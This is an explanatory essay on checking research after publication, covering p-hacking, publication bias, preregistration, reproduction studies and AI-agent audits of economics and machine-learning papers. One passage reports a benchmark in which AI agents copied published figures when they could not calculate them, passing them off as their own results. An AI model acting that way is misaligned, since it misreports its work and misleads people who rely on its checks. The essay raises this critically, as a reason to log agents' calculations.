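# Checking published findings after publication: what it catches, what it misses and what it costs

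## How selection makes published findings false

Post-publication verification is the independent checking of a research result after publication. A checker may rerun the original code, analyse the original data in a different way, or repeat the whole study. The main check before publication is peer review, in which other researchers read the manuscript and advise the journal. But reviewers see only what authors choose to write up, which tends to be what came out well. This leads to selection bias, in which people report and publish results because of how they came out, so the published record overstates what is true. This can happen even if every number in every paper is correct.

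### The p-value and the 5% threshold

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to a drug or a placebo, and the drug group does somewhat better. Two random groups nearly always differ a little, so the researchers want to know whether chance alone could plausibly explain the gap. They usually calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. If p = 0.05, a worthless drug would still show a difference at least this large 5% of the time. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is 0.05 or less and treat anything higher as a failure to find an effect. Colquhoun (2014), who uses the same drug example in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calls this cut-off entirely arbitrary.

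The calculation of a p-value assumes that there is no effect, so it contains no information about how often effects are real. A p-value of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean there is a 5% chance that the finding is false, though people often read it that way.

The 5% also holds only for a single test that the researchers would have reported whatever the result. Suppose they run twenty independent comparisons and none of the effects is real. Each comparison has a 95% chance of missing the threshold, so the chance that all twenty miss it is 0.95^20, or 36%, and the chance that at least one comes out significant is 64%. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − α)^N, where α is the threshold and N is the number of comparisons. The chance of at least one false positive is 23% with five comparisons, 40% with ten and 95% with sixty.

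A reader who sees only the comparison selected for publication cannot tell whether it was the only test planned. In its statement on p-values, reproduced in *The Waves and the Sigmas* (2016), the American Statistical Association therefore calls selectively reported p-values "essentially uninterpretable" and asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed.

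### Publication bias, p-hacking and cherry-picking

Selection can happen between studies, inside one study, or in the choice of what to test a claim on.

Publication bias is selection between studies, in which whether a study gets published depends on its result. The clearest evidence comes from lists of all the studies in a group, published or not. Drug companies must register trials with the US Food and Drug Administration, and *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) cites a count of registered antidepressant trials. Of 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive. Of 24 negative trials, 3 were published as negative and another 5 were recast as positive. The social sciences have a similar list from a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers. *Transparency and Reproducibility* (Christensen and Miguel, 2020) reports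 that null results from those experiments were 40 percentage points less likely than strong ones to reach a journal, and 60 points less likely to be written up at all. Much of the selection therefore happens when researchers decide what to write up, before any editor is involved.

The high share of positive results in print is weaker evidence, since good guesses and sensitive tests would also raise it, but those alone can't easily explain a share this high. In 1959 the statistician Theodore Sterling found that 97% of the articles using significance tests in four journals supported their hypothesis, according to *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a figure of 89.6% for a sample of 3,066 recent claims. The problem also predates the modern pressure to publish. *Publication bias in the social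 sciences since 1959* (Jerke, Velicu and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,340 test statistics from one economics journal and found bias dating back decades, clustered first at the 10% threshold and later at the 5% threshold.

P-hacking happens within a study, when a researcher tries several analyses of the same data and reports one that looks significant. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured its effect by simulating thousands of datasets of pure noise and analysing each as a flexible researcher might. On its own, choosing between two related outcomes, or their average, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Adding ten more observations per group when the first test was not significant gave a rate of 7.7%, and choosing whether to adjust for gender gave 11.7%. Combining all three produced a significant effect in 30.9% of the datasets. Adding the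 option to drop one of three experimental conditions raised the rate to 60.7%.

They also produced a false result with real people. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their birth dates. When the analysis adjusted for the age of each student's father, the Beatles listeners came out nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). A song cannot change a birth date, yet the data were real and the statistical method was legitimate.

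In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated twelve such strategies. Choosing among ten unrelated outcomes gave false positives about 40% of the time, as the formula predicts, and trying different rules for discarding outliers gave them almost 30% of the time. Larger samples did not reduce the false positives from choosing among outcomes.

Researchers can do all of this in good faith. In *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken describe a researcher who runs only one test but picks it after looking at the data, and would have picked another if the data had looked different. Her p-value is as invalid as if she had run every test she might have picked. Preregistration, in which researchers file their analysis plan before they see the data, is meant to address this problem.

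Cherry-picking means reporting only the datasets, outcomes or trials on which a claim looks good. (Someone who measures ten outcomes and reports one is arguably both cherry-picking and p-hacking.) Komiyama and Maehara are concerned with machine learning, where the developer of a new algorithm shows that it beats an older one on datasets the developer chose, and hundreds may be available. If the new algorithm is no better than the old one, trying it on twenty datasets and publishing the best result gives the same 64% chance of a false positive. Each published number may be accurate, because the distortion comes from leaving out the other datasets.

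Researchers dispute how much harm p-hacking does in practice. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) searched the text of published papers and found signs of p-hacking throughout science, but judged its effect weak compared with the real effects under study. This is more reassuring about meta-analyses, which pool many studies of one question, than about a single surprising paper.

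### What share of significant findings is false

The probability that a significant finding is false also depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true and on the tests' statistical power, which is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Colquhoun imagines testing 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work and 900 do nothing. With 80% power, the tests detect 80 of the working drugs. With a 5% false positive rate, they also pass 45 of the drugs that do nothing. So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are false, even though nobody p-hacked or hid anything.

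Now let selection raise the error rate to 30%, roughly what Simmons and colleagues got from three ordinary freedoms. The useless drugs now yield 270 significant results, against the same 80 true ones, and 77% of the findings are false. (The same flexibility would also rescue some of the 20 real effects that the tests had missed. Even if it rescued every one, the share would still be 73%.)

| Of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 true | True and significant | False and significant | Share false |
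|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error rate | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 30% error rate | 80 | 270 | 77% |

*A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'* challenges the guess that only one hypothesis in ten is true. If scientists guess right 55% of the time, the false share drops from 36% to 5%. This seems a fair objection to 36% as a figure for science in general, but a higher share of true hypotheses protects much less against selection. With 55% of hypotheses true and a 30% false positive rate, testing 1,000 hypotheses would still produce 135 false findings and 440 true ones, making 23% of the findings false. Low power raises the false share. At 30% power, which *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* describes as common in published neuroscience, 60% of the positives in Colquhoun's example are false before any selection.

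Christensen and Miguel get a similar result from a model by the medical researcher John Ioannidis, which includes the chance that a researcher presents a non-finding as a finding. If a third of hypotheses are true and power is 50%, 17% of significant findings are false when that chance is zero, and 51% are false when it is 30%.

Selection also exaggerates the size of true effects. Colquhoun simulated 100,000 experiments in which the true difference was 1. Among those that reached significance, the average measured difference was 1.14, because experiments that overestimated the difference by chance were more likely to reach significance. The exaggeration is larger when power is lower.

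### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

Nissen and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when further studies weed out false claims. In the model, researchers test a single claim repeatedly. In one setting, a test comes out positive 60% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Positive results are always published, and negative ones are published with some lower probability. Readers start at even odds and revise their belief correctly after each publication, except that they assume every study was published. Once their belief passes 99.9%, the claim counts as fact and testing stops. If their belief falls below 0.1%, they discard the claim.

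A published positive result multiplies readers' odds that a claim is true by 12 (60% divided by 5%). A published negative divides them by about 2.4 (95% divided by 40%), so it takes nearly three published negatives to undo one positive. For a false claim, researchers obtain nineteen negatives per positive, and if all of them were published, belief in the claim would fall sharply. If only one negative in ten is published, readers see 1.9 negatives per positive, and the average new paper moves them towards believing the false claim. If one in five is published, they see 3.8, and belief falls. The paper's full calculation likewise shows that a false claim is likely to become accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published. The antidepressant trials, at little more than 10%, were below that threshold. In the model, true claims are nearly always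 accepted, whatever the publication rate.

Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim does not fix this. When the average published paper moves readers away from the truth, more papers move them further away, and in one setting with a high error rate, stricter standards made false claims more likely to be accepted as fact. P-hacking worsens the problem because readers then give each positive result more weight than it deserves. A negative result is surprising when it contradicts a widely believed claim. If such results become easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance, far fewer false claims end up accepted as fact.

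Among other things, the model leaves out that researchers may lose interest in a claim that keeps giving mixed results, and that a false fact may later conflict with other facts and be re-examined. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* also limits its argument, in its closing discussion, to small facts that a dozen or two studies settle, unlike the link between smoking and cancer. Still, the model gives reason to doubt that more research on the same question will correct the record by itself. This applies to checks as much as to original studies, because checking adds to the false confidence if the failed checks stay unpublished.

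### Four kinds of check and the data each one uses

Terms for the different checks vary between fields. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) defines reproducibility as getting the same results from the same analysis of the same data. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* distinguishes this from robustness, which concerns alternative analyses of the same data, and replicability, which concerns new data. Komiyama and Maehara propose the dataset audit, in which a "reporter" publishes a claim on chosen datasets and an "inspector" then tests it on others drawn at random.

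| Check | What the checker does | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Runs the same analysis to see whether the published numbers return | The original data |
| Re-analysis | Analyses the data in a different but defensible way | The original data |
| Dataset audit | Tests a claimed method on datasets drawn afresh from the whole population of relevant ones | Datasets that the checker draws, without the author's choosing |
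| Replication | Tests the same claim again | Data that the original study did not use, whether newly collected or already in existence |

The last column matters most. A chance pattern in a set of data is still there when someone checks the same data again. Anyone who reruns the analysis of the Beatles experiment on the same twenty birth dates will get p = 0.040. The Simply Statistics blog post *Treading a New Path for Reproducible Research* (2013) makes the general point that a reproducible analysis need not be correct. Re-analysis can reveal somewhat more. If the result disappears without the adjustment for father's age, it depended on that one choice. But when a result survives every reasonable analysis, the sample may still have been a fluke, and only data that the author did not select can rule this out.

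If nobody made a mistake, all 350 significant findings from the example above would pass a rerun of their code, including the 270 false ones. If each claim were instead tested once on new data, with a single analysis fixed in advance and the original 80% power, the false-positive rate would return to 5%. About 13 or 14 of the false findings would then pass, along with 64 of the 80 true ones. The false share of the findings that pass would fall from 77% to about 17%, but 16 true findings would fail.

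In one such case from the American Scientist article, the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found that political extremists saw shades of grey as closer to black or white than moderates did. The effect was large and statistically significant, and it fitted their theory. Before publishing, they repeated the experiment on a large new sample with the analysis fixed beforehand. The repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance if the first estimate was right, but its result was not significant (p = 0.59).

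Collecting new data exposes results that came from luck or selection, but not results that came from a faulty method if the checker uses the same method. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* proves that a false result can replicate almost every time. In its extreme example, researchers who set their significance threshold at 100% will reject a true null hypothesis in every study, and so will everyone who repeats their work with the same threshold.

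## What checks before publication catch and what they miss

Submission-time controls are checks that researchers and journals carry out before a paper appears. The main ones are preregistration, detailed pre-analysis plans, Registered Reports, and journal checks of data and code. They act at different stages of a study, so they block different kinds of selection.

### How each control works

To preregister a study, researchers describe it in a public registry before they see the results. The registry dates the entry and keeps it unchanged, so readers can compare the plan with the published paper. In psychology, preregistration normally includes a plan for analysing the data, but in economics it often doesn't. The American Economic Association's registry for randomised trials, launched in 2013, requires only basic information. About half of the researchers who register there attach an analysis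 plan, according to *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024).

A full pre-analysis plan is meant to prevent p-hacking by setting out the hypotheses, outcomes, data-cleaning rules and statistical models in advance. A plan for the Beatles experiment would have fixed how many students to recruit and whether to adjust for the father's age, leaving only a 5% chance of finding a significant effect of the song. Researchers may still try other analyses, but readers can tell which ones came later. However, a plan doesn't oblige anyone to publish the study, and editors still see the results before deciding whether to accept it.

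A Registered Report deals with that second problem by moving the publication decision to before the data are collected. Researchers submit their introduction and methods, and reviewers judge the question and the design. If the journal is satisfied, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers do what they proposed. A second round of review checks that they did. Editors can no longer favour positive results, and authors have little reason to shelve a null result.

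Checks of data and code come last, usually after a journal has accepted a paper. Several leading journals in economics and management require authors to submit their data and code, which a data editor checks before publication. This catches missing files and coding mistakes, but it doesn't block the selection of results, because p-hacked results can be reproduced from the same data and code. *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026) describes a more basic check at *Science*, which has worked with the company DataSeer to see whether authors share their data and code as the journal requires.

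Data editors also can't check results when they can't obtain the data. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) points out that many social scientists use proprietary data that they are not allowed to share, and that a former data editor of *Management Science* called the current system unsustainable when resigning. The paper proposes that authors run their code in a secure computing environment, which would issue a cryptographic proof that the code had run correctly. The journal would then not have to rerun the code, but the proof would not reveal analyses that the authors tried first and dropped.

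### Registered Reports and positive results

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 Registered Reports that psychology journals had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Part of this gap may exist because the hypotheses in Registered Reports were less likely to be true. Researchers choose whether to submit a Registered Report, and those who doubt a claim or want to repeat another team's study have more reason to want a guarantee of publication than those who expect a clear positive result.

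This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because even if every hypothesis were true, tests with 80% power would come out positive only 80% of the time. The 44% figure is what we would expect if about half of the hypotheses were true and the tests had 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias and fewer false positives are a plausible part of the explanation. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of the early decision from that of the binding plan, because every Registered Report has both.

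### Trials with and without a plan

The best evidence on registration and plans comes from economics, where some researchers register with a plan and others without one. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from the 314 articles on randomised trials that 15 leading journals published from 2018 to 2021. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of those had a plan.

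Their main method is to look for a surplus of results just past the 5% significance threshold, which corresponds to a z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.96. Real effects give no reason for a jump at 1.96, so a surplus just above that value and a shortage just below it suggest that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance or that results below the threshold went unpublished. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it misses p-hacking that moves a result well past the threshold.

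Preregistration by itself made little difference. Among results with a z-statistic between 1.46 and 2.46, the share above the significance threshold was 2 percentage points lower in preregistered trials than in others (p = 0.449). The p-value implies a margin of error wide enough to allow a reduction of about 7 points, so this doesn't prove that preregistration has no effect. A second method, which estimates how many times more likely a significant result is to be published than a non-significant one, also gave similar results for preregistered trials and the rest.

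| Randomised trials in economics | Publication advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 times |
| Preregistered, all | 1.65 times |
| Preregistered with a plan | 1.38 times |
| Preregistered without a plan | 2.09 times |

Preregistered trials with a plan did better than those without one at the 5% threshold, where their share of borderline results above the threshold was about 10 points lower, but not at the 10% threshold. They did no better on this test than trials that weren't preregistered. The 10-point gap may therefore be due as much to the unusually poor showing of trials registered without a plan as to any benefit of planning. One possible reason for that poor showing is that some researchers register only because the American Economic Association's journals have required it for field experiments since 2018.

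Brodeur and colleagues treat the comparison of plans as exploratory because they hadn't preregistered it. They also warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory. The evidence they cite from medicine is mixed. One unpublished study found no change in p-values near the thresholds after medical journals began to require registration, while another found that registration requirements for drug trials reduced bias in favour of the sponsor.

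Randomised trials may also have the fewest problems for plans to fix. An earlier study by members of the same team applied the same method to papers that rely on instrumental variables, a technique for inferring cause and effect from non-experimental data. It found that a significant result was 4.72 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one. Plans could in principle do more good in such research, but the data often exist before the research starts, which makes it hard to prove that the plan came first.

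### What gets past a plan

About a third of the estimates in the preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention, and in eight of the 83 articles every main estimate did. Psychology journals commonly expect authors to point out such departures, but economics has no such norm. Other registrations were too vague for readers to tell whether the article had departed from them. A researcher who registers "health outcomes" rather than "incidence of cardiac arrest" can measure ten things, report one, and still appear to have followed the plan.

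Omissions are just as hard to detect from the published paper. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study of the US survey-experiment programme described earlier, for which the original questionnaires are on file. About 40% of the programme's studies left out some of their experimental conditions, and about 70% left out some of the outcomes they had measured.

Many departures from a plan are innocent, as when participants drop out or an early result changes which question is worth asking next. Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, explains that plans are hard to write when later tests depend on earlier results. If a researcher chooses each of ten yes-or-no tests in light of all the previous answers, a complete plan must cover 1,024 sequences of results. Duflo, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *In Praise of Moderation*, conclude that researchers can usually get the main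 benefits of a plan by filling in only the registry's fields. Results from economics trials give little support to this conclusion, at least with the way researchers fill in those fields now.

A World Bank blog post describes a way to make plans easier to write. Researchers explore one part of the data, write a plan based on what they find, and then test it on the rest. Because the final test uses only part of the data, it has less power unless the dataset is very large.

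Researchers can also write a plan after looking at the data. Burlig (2018) argues that a plan is credible only if a registry archives it before the researcher has access to the data. Brodeur and colleagues used a looser rule, counting a trial as preregistered if its registry entry predated the end of the trial. When they required the entry to predate the start, only 29 articles qualified. A time stamp can't show what researchers had already seen when they filed a plan. Brodeur's team filed the plan for their own study after collecting the test statistics but, by their account, before analysing them. Since they can't prove this, they ask readers to treat the whole study as exploratory.

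Even an honest, detailed plan leaves researchers free to choose which studies to publish. Suppose a team preregisters five studies of effects that don't exist, follows every plan exactly and publishes only significant results. The team has a 23% chance of getting at least one, and the published paper will look impeccable. The registry records the other four studies, but a reader has to search for them and recognise that they belong together. Registered Reports give better protection, because the journal agrees to publish each study before anyone knows its result.

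Neither format stops researchers from selecting favorable datasets, because no plan for a single study covers the data they tried before the study began. A developer who has already run a new algorithm on twenty datasets can preregister a comparison on the one where it performed best and follow the plan exactly. An economist can do the same with countries or time periods.

### Whether replication makes plans unnecessary

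Given these gaps, the effort may be better spent on repeating studies, as Coffman and Niederle (2015) argue in *Pre-analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible*. They calculate that three to five replications are enough to correct even very inaccurate beliefs. This holds, they say, even with modest bias among the replicators, some of whom may be determined to prove or disprove the original or may do the work badly.

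A simple calculation makes the figure plausible. Suppose readers are 99% sure of a false claim, and each replication has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. A replication then fails 95% of the time if the claim is false and 20% of the time if it is true, so each failure divides the odds that the claim is true by 4.75. Readers should be 48% sure of the claim after three failures and 4% sure after five.

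Replication also did better than planning in the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses. Replicating each p-hacked finding once left a false share of about 17%, compared with 36% if perfect plans had prevented the p-hacking. Doing both would reduce it to about 3%, which is a good case for combining them when the stakes justify the cost.

But the argument depends heavily on the quality of the replications. If they have only 30% power, each failure divides the odds that the finding is true by less than 1.4, and it takes about fifteen failures in a row to bring a belief down from 99% to 50%. Readers also have to see the failures. In the model by Nissen and colleagues, more studies made matters worse when too few of the negative ones were published. And someone has to carry out the three to five replications, when replications are scarce in economics. Coffman and Niederle recognise this and, in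 a newsletter for economists (CSWEP, 2015), call on the profession to value replication work and provide places to publish it. Until that happens, a plan has the advantage of working even if nobody repeats the study.

Some studies can't be repeated, or can be repeated only at great expense. A government may introduce a reform only once, and a field trial can take years and involve whole communities. Olken cites work by Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, who showed that researchers with opposite agendas could each have picked significant results from the same real-world study to tell coherent but opposite stories. When no one can rerun the study to settle such a dispute, a plan is the main protection. Coffman and Niederle's title allows for this by limiting their strongest claim to cases where replication is feasible. But researchers find it hardest to stick to a plan during long field trials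 in unstable places, which are also hard to repeat.

### When searching for a good result becomes cheap

All these controls developed when each extra analysis took a researcher some effort. AI coding agents have removed much of that effort. In a 2026 working paper, the statistician Nic Fishman and the economist Gabriel Sekeres examine how this affects journals' ability to screen papers. They timed an automated reproduction of a paper's main analysis at 14 minutes. In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, the blogger dyb reports that the fastest comparable human reanalysis took 40 hours, about 172 times as long.

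Economics journals expect authors to back up a result with re-analyses called "robustness checks", but authors choose which ones to show. In *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, Sekeres uses a simplified model in which a journal publishes any paper with a fixed number of favourable checks. Suppose the number is five and each check has an independent 5% chance of favouring a false claim. An author who runs exactly five checks has about a one in three million chance of passing with a false claim. The chance rises to 10% for an author who runs 50 checks and submits the best five, and to 97% for one who runs 200. True claims pass too, so when authors run that many checks, the editor learns almost nothing from seeing five favourable ones.

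Fishman and Sekeres estimate that a typical paper, which now reports 50 regressions, would need to report about 7,000 to keep the false share of accepted findings at 5%. They offer this figure as a sign that counting checks no longer works. It is not a target, and it is imprecise because it rests on 103 economics papers and a single comparison of speeds. In their model, making authors disclose more results works better than demanding a lower p-value.

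They propose changing who picks the checks. Before seeing any results, the author commits to a list of every reasonable way to analyse the data, and the journal then audits that list. In Sekeres's version, the editor requests checks from the list at random. If one claim in ten is true and the checks have 80% power, a claim has a 64% chance of being true after passing one random check and a 97% chance after passing two. The 97% figure is surely too high in practice, because the model treats the checks as independent even though they use the same data. Sekeres acknowledges this failing.

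The audit also can't stop an author from searching among hypotheses for one that passes. Suppose the journal runs every analysis on the list and a false claim still has a 1% chance of passing. An author who tries a hundred false claims before submitting has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. Sekeres regards this as the central unsolved problem, and it also arises when authors choose a dataset.

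Preregistration is especially easy to get around in experiments on AI systems, since a new run takes seconds and costs cents. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The same experiment could show strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on choices such as the prompt wording and the model version. A researcher could easily complete the whole experiment before registering it.

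The same agents can help reviewers. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) notes that reviewers who would never have had the patience to work through an author's messy code can now have an agent rerun it and try variations. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts automated checks for fake citations or results that don't reproduce, but objects to automatically rejecting papers for lacking preregistration or robustness checks. The economics trials support this objection in the case of registration, which on its own did not distinguish the more credible papers.

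Agents could also keep a record of the search. In *ACORN*, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026) propose a reporting checklist that the agent drafts from its conversations with the researchers, who then correct and approve it. It covers preregistration and how much freedom the researchers had in their analysis. If researchers published the full conversations, readers could count the unsuccessful analyses. But the checklist makes publishing them optional, and a researcher can always keep unsuccessful analyses out of the conversations by running them in a separate project.

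## Rerunning the original data and code

A reproduction reruns the original analysis on the original data. It needs no new participants or experiments, and the checker knows in advance what the answer should be. Papers can still fail, although most readers assume that any paper would pass. An author may mistype a figure while copying it into a table, or correct the dataset after producing half of the results, and the finished paper would not show it.

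### How to run a reproduction

The checker looks for the data and code in the paper, its supplements and public repositories, and asks the authors for anything missing. When the authors can't share their data, the checker can sometimes rebuild the dataset from its original source, such as a public survey. The checker can test more papers this way, but a mismatch is harder to interpret because the checker has to guess at any step the paper doesn't describe.

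The checker can run the authors' code or write new code from the paper's description. Running the authors' code is quick and directly tests whether it produces the published numbers, but it also repeats any mistake in the code. If one line accidentally drops every participant over 60, a rerun will drop them too, and the numbers will match. New code would probably expose the mistake, but it produces more false alarms because written descriptions are rarely complete. It seems sensible to run the authors' code first and then compare it with the paper's description.

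Checkers also have to choose whether to start from the raw data or the final dataset, which researchers usually produce by excluding some participants, recoding answers and merging files. Starting from the final dataset is faster, raises fewer privacy problems and isolates the statistical analysis. Starting from the raw data also tests the cleaning, which involves many of the choices that make p-hacking possible, such as which outliers to drop. In machine learning, a check can likewise start from saved results. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, point out that a script may recreate a table from these results without rerunning the experiments that produced them. A checker who doesn't notice will report a pass without having repeated the experiments.

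Before running anything, the checker should decide which results to test and how close a match has to be. Otherwise the checker, like the original researcher, can make choices that favor the more interesting conclusion. It is reasonable to require an exact match for a simple average or regression. Simulations and neural-network training involve chance, so their output varies from run to run, and requiring an exact match would reject sound work. If the tolerance is too loose, however, the checker will miss real errors. Dong and colleagues ask authors to state a tolerance for each table and figure in advance. Authors know best how much their results vary, though they also have an interest in setting a loose tolerance.

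The log should record separately whether the code ran, whether its output matched and what seems to have gone wrong, because "failed" alone could mean anything from a missing file to a wrong conclusion. If an AI agent does the work, the log also has to show that the agent calculated the number itself. Dong and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents that had the paper sometimes copied its published figures when missing files made the calculation impossible.

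Finally, the checker sends any discrepancies to the authors before publishing them. The *Handbook for Reproduction and Replication Studies*, a guide for social scientists, includes a template for asking authors to comment on a replication's results. This step is important because a failed check may only reflect a limit that the authors have already declared, such as private data or an experiment too long to rerun. At STAI-X 2026, a machine-learning conference, Dong and colleagues had an agent check 133 tables and figures in 36 accepted papers shortly before publication. Of the 85 checks that failed, 68 required nothing from the authors. Three of the 48 successful checks did call for a clarification or repair. Human reviewers raised 20 issues about ten papers with their authors and eventually closed every issue, although some of the results remained unverified.

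Authors can also persuade a checker to dismiss a real problem. In a test that Dong and colleagues cite, an AI reviewer gave better assessments after someone rewrote the authors' checklist explanations, though the manuscripts hadn't changed. A careful checker therefore writes down a verdict before contacting the authors and keeps it alongside the revised one.

### How often the numbers return

Miske and colleagues followed a procedure of this kind for a stratified random sample of 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals. They couldn't begin on most of the papers, because they obtained neither data nor code for 430 of them (71.7%). Data were available, publicly or on request, for 146 papers (24.3%). The share with data was 54% in political science, 39% in economics and 3% in education.

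For another 37 papers, the team found the source data and could try to rebuild the dataset. In the end, analysts assessed 145 papers. They reproduced 52.6% precisely, meaning that every statistic they checked for a claim matched, and 72.1% at least approximately. (These figures come from the accepted manuscript. The version in *Nature* has slightly different totals: 24.0% of papers with data, and 53.6% and 73.5% of 143 papers reproduced.)

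An approximate match allowed each statistic to differ by up to 15% and each p-value by up to 0.05. This is fairly lenient, since a result reported as p = 0.04 could be recomputed as p = 0.08 and still count, although it would no longer be significant at the 5% threshold.

| What the analysts had | Papers | Reproduced precisely | Reproduced at least approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
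| The authors' data only | 22 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Source data only | 40 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

When the analysts had both data and code, they reproduced 63% of papers by doing little more than running the code. For papers in the bottom row, they had to reconstruct the dataset as well as the analysis, so the low rates there don't show that those papers contain more errors. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing code, because authors who share it may be more careful. For the same reason, the 72.1% may be too high for papers whose authors shared nothing.

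More recent papers were more likely to come with data, but among the papers analysts tested, they reproduced no better than older ones. The team confirmed, at least approximately, the results of about 105 of the original 600 papers (17%). Most of the others remain untested, so they can't be counted as wrong.

A failed rerun doesn't prove that a paper is wrong. If the code reproduces the paper's numbers from the final dataset but not from the raw data, the authors may have made a mistake in cleaning the data or excluded people without saying so. They may also have cleaned the data correctly but not shared the raw file or the cleaning script. Whatever the cause, outsiders can't trace the published numbers back to what the participants did.

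### A language model and 4,452 economics packages

Checks by people cover little of the literature. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) observe that recent projects took hundreds of trained researchers and still assessed only a negligible fraction of it. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, gave the work to a large language model. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for the AI company Anthropic, which has not endorsed the results.)

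They downloaded every available replication package (the data and code that accompany an article) for papers published since 2000 in five leading economics journals. For each of the 4,452 packages, the workflow tries to reproduce the original calculations and compares the output with the published article and its appendix. It also tests how sensitive the results are to small changes in the data, then looks for faster or more accurate ways to do the same calculations and for useful extensions of the analysis.

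The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, 78% of the total. Miske and colleagues precisely reproduced about two thirds of the economics papers they tested, but their analysts checked an average of five claims per economics paper. A whole article and its appendix can contain hundreds of numbers, which gives more chances for a mismatch. Even if 99% of all numbers matched and mismatches occurred independently, an article with 150 numbers would have a 78% chance of at least one mismatch.

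The total also doesn't show how serious the discrepancies are. Either a rounding error in an appendix or a reversed sign in the main table would be enough to add an article to the count. Some of the flags may be the workflow's own errors, since Schwartz and colleagues say the reproduction step is partly a check on whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly. They are still improving the workflow, and its calculations are less complete for appendices than for the articles themselves. For now, the 3,460 articles are best treated as candidates for further checking.

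A similar tool for machine learning has had a more informative test. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues took 100 random papers from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and had an agent compare each paper's claims with its code. A second pass tried to refute the agent's findings. The system reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with retrievable code and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Eleven researchers examined 120 findings from 30 papers and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial.

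That is a low rate of false alarms, but the test did not measure what the system missed, and the economics workflow may be more or less accurate. It is also unclear how many of the discrepancies would change a paper's conclusion. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that another tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, found at least one error in 99.2% of the AI papers it checked. Only 31% of the NeurIPS papers had an error that might affect how readers interpret the results.

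Schwartz and colleagues also removed small amounts of data from 1,908 articles to see how much the results changed. In 963 of them, dropping a single unit changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. This sensitivity may be more worrying than a mismatched digit, because even a perfect rerun wouldn't reveal it. But an estimate near zero can easily double, so this doesn't mean that half of the articles depend on a single unit.

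### Agent audits of machine-learning papers

In July 2026, two groups used AI agents to check papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One was SAI, a research-review company that Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago co-founded. It published its audit on its own blog, and most of the news coverage is based on that post. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026).

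SAI examined all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation, about 0.7% of submissions. Its system downloads the code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the output with each claim in the paper. It completed reproductions for 105 papers, about as many as had public code. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight of those. 程 counts the 34 among the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, and describes the other 58 as papers that could not be reproduced. This overstates the result, because a paper with 40% of its claims reproduced would be among the 58.

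A low score can also reflect missing results rather than bad ones. The median paper scored 28% to 30%, depending on the minimum number of checkable claims required for inclusion. When SAI left out experiments that its system hadn't run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. Money was one obstacle, as SAI put the median cost of a full rerun at about $8,900.

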